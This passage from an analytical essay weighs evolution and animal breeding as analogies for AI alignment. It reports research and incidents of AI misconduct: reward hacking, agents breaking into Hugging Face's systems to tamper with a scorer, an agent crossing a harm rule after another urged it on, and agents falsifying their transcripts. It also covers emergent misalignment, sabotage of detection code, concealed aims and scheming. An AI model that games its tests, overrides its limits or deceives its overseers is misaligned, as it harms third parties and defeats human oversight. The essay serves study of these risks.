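Another participant pointed out that selection had produced working camouflage in the tiger, so the example could equally suggest that developers will get the behaviour they care about, with harmless oddities elsewhere. This critic added that developers can give a network billions of examples of what they want, which no dog breeder can do, and that networks tend to learn simple patterns rather than arbitrary ones. The staff member accepted that networks have this tendency but did not think it was strong enough to solve the problem. Both sides agreed that developers do not yet know which examples would make a superintelligent AI safe.

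A test of behaviour can also fail to distinguish between motives. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are friendly, 100 act friendly only when they expect a test, and 800 are openly hostile. Choosing those that pass removes the 800, but half of the remaining 200 are pretending, and repeating the same test won't change that proportion. Foxes are poor evidence about this danger because a month-old pup presumably doesn't know that its response to a hand will decide whether it breeds, whereas a capable AI might well know that developers are testing it.

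Dogs and foxes also never became more capable than their breeders. A dog that dislikes its kennel cannot redesign it. Domestic animals have not gained anything like the technology that separated human desires from fitness, either. A few tame foxes escaped for days and all came back, but Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild. The selectively bred humans in Christiano's hypothetical would be a much better test than any real animal.

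Breeders also had time to correct their mistakes. The fox experiment used about 45,000 animals in its first 40 years, and a misjudged fox could do little more harm than biting someone. AI developers can also discard a bad version and train another, often much faster than foxes breed. This works only while the failures are small enough to survive. Christiano's proposal depends on the overseers noticing that friendliness is weakening before the creatures they oversee are powerful enough to stop them.

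### An attitude toward the selector

People's indifference to natural selection is unsurprising, because selection never favoured them for their attitude toward it. Belyaev's team did select foxes for their attitude toward people, and got affection in one line and aggression in the other. So whether a shaping process makes agents friendly, indifferent or hostile toward whoever runs it depends largely on what the process rewards. This weakens the general claim that imperfect training will mostly produce agents that are not hostile, because even imperfect selection can strengthen hostility if hostile behaviour succeeds.

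It also matters whom the selected creature is friendly toward. A dog bred to guard a house or flock may be devoted to its owner but dangerous to visitors. Likewise, if developers successfully selected an AI for friendliness toward themselves, it could still treat other people badly.

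## How trained AI models have gone wrong

Many of the failures seen in language models look indifferent, as an optimist would expect from the way humans drifted from inclusive fitness. Others look hostile, and these seem to depend on a feature of AI training that natural selection lacked.

### How training differs from evolution

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and learns to predict what comes next. An algorithm called gradient descent compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then shape the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens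 whatever earned a high score.

By the second stage, the network already has some grasp of human notions such as goodness and badness, and of detailed human personalities. Carlsmith, who now works for the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said in a December 2025 talk that training could turn such notions into motives, which natural selection could not do with inclusive fitness.

However, early humans knew what a grandchild was. An overriding desire for grandchildren would have served their fitness better than the mix of curiosity and desire for comfort and status that people have, but natural selection did not produce one. A shaping process like selection can therefore instill a goal only if the creature has the relevant concept and the process can attach a motive to it.

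*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that gradient descent is much better placed than natural selection to shape values. Selection could change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that the brain learns during life. Gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter, including those that store what the network has learned. Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, think training resembles upbringing more than evolution. A child raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest, for example, will predictably condemn it too.

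Children learn to say what adults reward, whatever they actually think. Training AI models has the same weakness. In the maze, for example, seeking doors and seeking red things earned identical scores. Developers can alter every parameter without knowing which ones contain a motive.

AI developers can, however, check their work. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer could pause evolution, try out clever test cases and make changes. Carlsmith adds that evolution did hardly any "red teaming", which means searching for situations in which a system misbehaves. An overseer who wanted humans to maximise their fitness could have given contraceptives to one small tribe and watched the birth rate, which the tribe would have had no reason to hide.

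### MacAskill's criticism and Gillen's reply

The philosopher William MacAskill made these differences central to his criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts evolution as a way to give a layperson the gist of training, or to show that a system may not do what its makers trained it for once circumstances change. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment will be, because evolution was not trying, in any meaningful sense, to make creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

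MacAskill also lists things that developers can do and evolution could not. They can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including some designed to make it fail. They can shape an individual mind throughout training, whereas evolution could only select among random genomes. They can look inside the network, at least to a limited extent. They can also train against a general desire for power, which evolution often favored.

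Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misstated the book's argument. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution and some AI examples to support the modest claim that a training environment affects a mind's preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. This claim concerns a single training run, before anyone examines the result and adjusts it.

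The book adds that some complications are hard to spot or patch, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time, corrected itself or built other AIs. It relies on all of this to conclude that alignment is unrealistically difficult at anything like the present level of understanding. Gillen thinks MacAskill left out these premises and then criticized the analogy for not establishing the conclusion on its own.

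Another researcher objected that the book does not separate a single run from the whole development process so carefully, and that few readers would take it that way. Gillen's version is the better argument, but it relies less on evolution. Nobody tried to spot or patch the drift of human desires away from fitness, so we can't learn from the human case how hard that would have been, and evidence for the premises about that difficulty has to come from AI.

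*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay written with help from MIRI staff, argues that companies patch symptoms without understanding their causes, so a model that researchers have worked hard to keep well-behaved can misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese.

### Reward hacking

Cheating is one of the best-documented failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) defines reward hacking as completing tasks in unintended ways that raise the reward or make it easier to get. It gives the example of a program that, about a decade ago, learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets repeatedly and never finishing the course.

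Current models also cheat. Most of their hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in the saved history of a piece of code, but some take more effort. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools) had to recreate a software package. It found a flaw in the testing interface, reached the original package and copied it into its submission, which earned a high reward. Its written reasoning had included the question of whether this was allowed.

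The rate of cheating varies greatly with the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts at a broader set of tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. These rates may not hold for newer models.

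Reward hacking is an imperfect parallel to contraception, because a couple who use contraception forgo what selection favoured, while the boat program got exactly what its training rewarded. The program's closest human counterpart would be a man who cared only about spreading his genes and did so through sperm banks. A reward hacker may therefore be pursuing the source objective if that means whatever the shaping process rewards, but it gives the objective no weight if that means what the developers hoped for. Neither case requires the hacker to want the developers to fail.

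An AI agent trained with reward may not want reward. Training strengthens habits that earned high scores, and the agent could repeat those habits where they earn nothing, much as a person salts her eggs without thinking about her inclusive fitness.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

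Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI emphasises attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver. The two accounts are compatible, since Greenblatt's own summary (2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick or tamper with it, and that some were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

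This was incidental harm on a large scale. The agents seem to have treated Hugging Face as a source of useful information, and nothing in these accounts suggests they wanted to harm the company. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The damage did not help them, because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score the test.

The evidence about motive is good but not conclusive. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which nobody can do with a beetle or a fox, but written reasoning may not reveal the real cause of an action. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it says such agents are often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

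Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. One paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and then another agent told it to go ahead. "Indifferent" may be slightly too strong for that agent, since it seems to have given some weight to a rule against harm, though perhaps none to Hugging Face itself. As in the earlier model of an agent with a weak second goal, a small weight can make no difference to the outcome when another aim has a larger one.

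### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that looked much more hostile. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. Nothing in the examples concerned people's welfare or the future of AI. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects.

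On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned by the researchers' standard, whereas the original model gave no such answers. In some answers, the retrained model said that AIs should enslave humans. In others, it praised Nazi leaders or suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The rate was about 6 per cent on a larger set of questions the researchers had chosen in advance, so the eight questions make the effect look more common than it was.

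Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) singles out one of their control experiments as defining it. In that experiment, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and fine-tuning on it largely failed to produce the broad misalignment. The new framing changed only what the code implied about whoever was supplying it.

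A second study connected this result to reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training, chosen because the cheats would work on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways, although nobody had trained it to.

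When the researchers asked the model to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about how to look aligned while concealing other aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it acted as an agent.

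Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced its wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, though it went on cheating at almost the same rate. So the cheating alone does not explain the wider misconduct, which seems to have depended on whether the training presented cheating as a transgression.

Betley's group wrote the bad examples and Anthropic's supplied the documents about cheating, so neither study shows how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. But Anthropic's tasks were real, and a model could discover cheats without help.

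### Characters learned from human text

Researchers have proposed that a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour adopts a malicious character it learned from its training text. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with the question of what kind of person would write such bad code. Pretraining rewards a network for inferring what kind of author wrote a text, because a con man and a careful doctor would continue a paragraph differently. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could then shift the model's estimate of which kind of author it should imitate.

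Bayes' rule shows why the security course would make such a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious author hides a flaw in a piece of code with probability 0.9, and an ordinary author leaves an unmentioned flaw with probability 0.05. Each flawed example multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 0.9/0.05 = 18. In a security course, both kinds of author would write the flawed code because the teacher asked for it, so the flawed examples would not change those odds.

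| Flawed examples seen | Probability of a malicious author, no explanation | Probability of a malicious author, security course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 0.1% |

A network need not calculate anything like this explicitly. A rival explanation is that the misalignment spreads as a by-product of optimisation. The adjustments that help with a narrow task may happen to lie along directions in the network that also control unrelated behaviour. The two explanations overlap, since a single direction could affect many subjects by representing an author's character.

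Work from 2026 supports the idea that the character exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated domains share a compact "persona core" in the unmodified model. Blocking this core during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to an unmodified model caused broad misalignment. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made the misalignment worse. This fits the idea that training involves inference about the author of the data, because bad advice on several subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one.

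Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such characters in four models. They used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, and compared each model before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features in well-behaved models, up to 62 per cent of responses became misaligned. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal.

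They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that had these effects, and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Such matches don't prove that the stories created the features, but they make human writing a plausible source.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward.

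Language models learn about tyrants and murderers before developers begin to shape their behaviour, so a small error in training may bring out a kind of hostility that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The models also learn about nurses, loyal friends and honest judges, and developers can try to bring those characters out instead. Evolution had no similar mechanism. An ancestral genome did not contain fully formed characters, some of them hostile to reproduction, that a small mutation could switch on, so selection had no easy way to produce creatures that hated fitness.

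It is harder to say whether a model in such a state is *opposed* to people in the strict sense. The model gains nothing by advising a stranger to take too many sleeping pills, so the harm doesn't look incidental. But a model that writes as a villain in one answer out of five has no settled wish to hurt anyone, or at least doesn't act on one consistently. Even so, a model with access to a company's computers could do as much damage while playing a villain as it could out of sincere hatred.

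### Odd motives and catastrophic ones

Yudkowsky and Soares treat failures of this kind as signs that AIs have alien drives. Their examples include models that blackmailed people in test scenarios, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users absurdly, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviours are recognisably human. Research on emergent misalignment supports their account of where some of the behaviour comes from. It gives less support to their optimism, because a superintelligent Hitler would not be safer than an alien. Barnett and colleagues also say that such behaviour is rare and that an AI morally similar to ordinary people would be acceptable. One reader answered that even an ordinary person with superhuman intelligence could become dangerous simply by having selfish preferences.

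Carlsmith accepts that AIs may well turn out strange. He quotes a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat, in which it repeated phrases such as "they parted illusions" to the point of nonsense, and he agrees that this could suggest an alien mind that might betray its users. He argues that a strange AI will behave strangely in some unfamiliar situations, but that this would be disastrous only if it happened in the situations that matter and took the form of seeking power.

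He draws a comparison with image classifiers, the programs that label photographs. Adding a carefully chosen pattern of noise to a photograph of a gorilla can make a classifier label it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. Classifiers process images very differently from people, but they still label most new photographs reasonably well.

A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that classifiers do not search. An AI that searches very hard for the best possible option will find unusual ones, and its values are most likely to differ from human values on those options. Two people who agree about everyday life might disagree badly about the best possible world. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry. He hopes developers can instead get AIs to refuse to lie or resist shutdown, much as a conscientious person refuses to do certain things. Such refusals do not require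 an AI to maximise anything, so an AI whose idea of honesty differed slightly from ours might still be safe enough.

He acknowledges that an AI pursuing a distant goal could look for a way around such refusals. The Hugging Face incident, seven months after his talk, gives this worry some support. Agents recognised a limit and then crossed it, even though their most distant goal was a test score.

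Carlsmith also argues that people should learn from good behaviour as well as bad. People who were alarmed by "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, should have become somewhat less alarmed when later assistants mostly behaved well. At the time of his talk, he had not seen any model reason that it was an alien, that its ideal world would be worthless to humans, and that it should therefore take over. According to published accounts, the July agents were trying to pass a test, so they do not fit that description either.

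An AI with some interest in power might still not seize it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a complicated mix of drives will probably have at least one that can never be satisfied, which would make it ambitious. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI only *some* reason to take over. Other motives could outweigh that reason if the attempt were difficult or likely to fail.

### What tests of today's models cannot show

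A failed test reveals a problem, but a passed test reveals much less. Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests. Its true failure rate could still be as high as *p*, where:

(1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 0.0003. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5 per cent. A model used a million times a day could therefore fail about 300 times a day and still have a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

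General tests may not reveal a model's misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only when certain keywords or contexts are present. Several apparent remedies, such as diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training. Similarly, Anthropic's model behaved well in conversation but badly as an agent. Neither case required a model clever enough to hide its misalignment deliberately.

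More capable models might scheme, which means deliberately behaving well to mislead their developers. Carlsmith considers scheming the great obstacle to learning from tests, because a scheming AI would be trying to make the developers' predictions wrong. People who used contraception, by contrast, were never trying to fool evolution. Developers would need some other way to rule out scheming before they could trust their experimental results.

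Yudkowsky and Soares think the hardest gap lies between an AI that could not kill everyone and one that could. *A reply to MacAskill* illustrates this with a ruler who gives his general one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but tests done before the general can stage a coup are weak evidence of what he will do once he can. The ruler cannot safely test him after that point, and the general might not believe a fake opportunity is real.

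Their critics doubt that the gap is so sharp. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to stop. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where developers can still notice and correct mistakes. The Hugging Face agents were arguably in that range. They did real damage, and OpenAI's alarms did not lead it to them until several days after the break-in, but it was able to stop them and study what had happened.

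Pessimists describe present-day safety work as insufficient rather than irrelevant, and MacAskill does not see how they can be so confident that it will remain insufficient when later AIs help with it. He still puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent.

Carlsmith suggests that developers test an AI at a fixed level of ability before widening what it is allowed to do, so that the two don't change at once. If engineers had copied a human brain into a computer, they could get to know that person well before trusting him with anything important. They would learn much less if they gave him an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day he started an important job. Testing an AI this way requires its abilities to stay fixed until the tests are finished, which a very rapid increase in AI capabilities would not allow.
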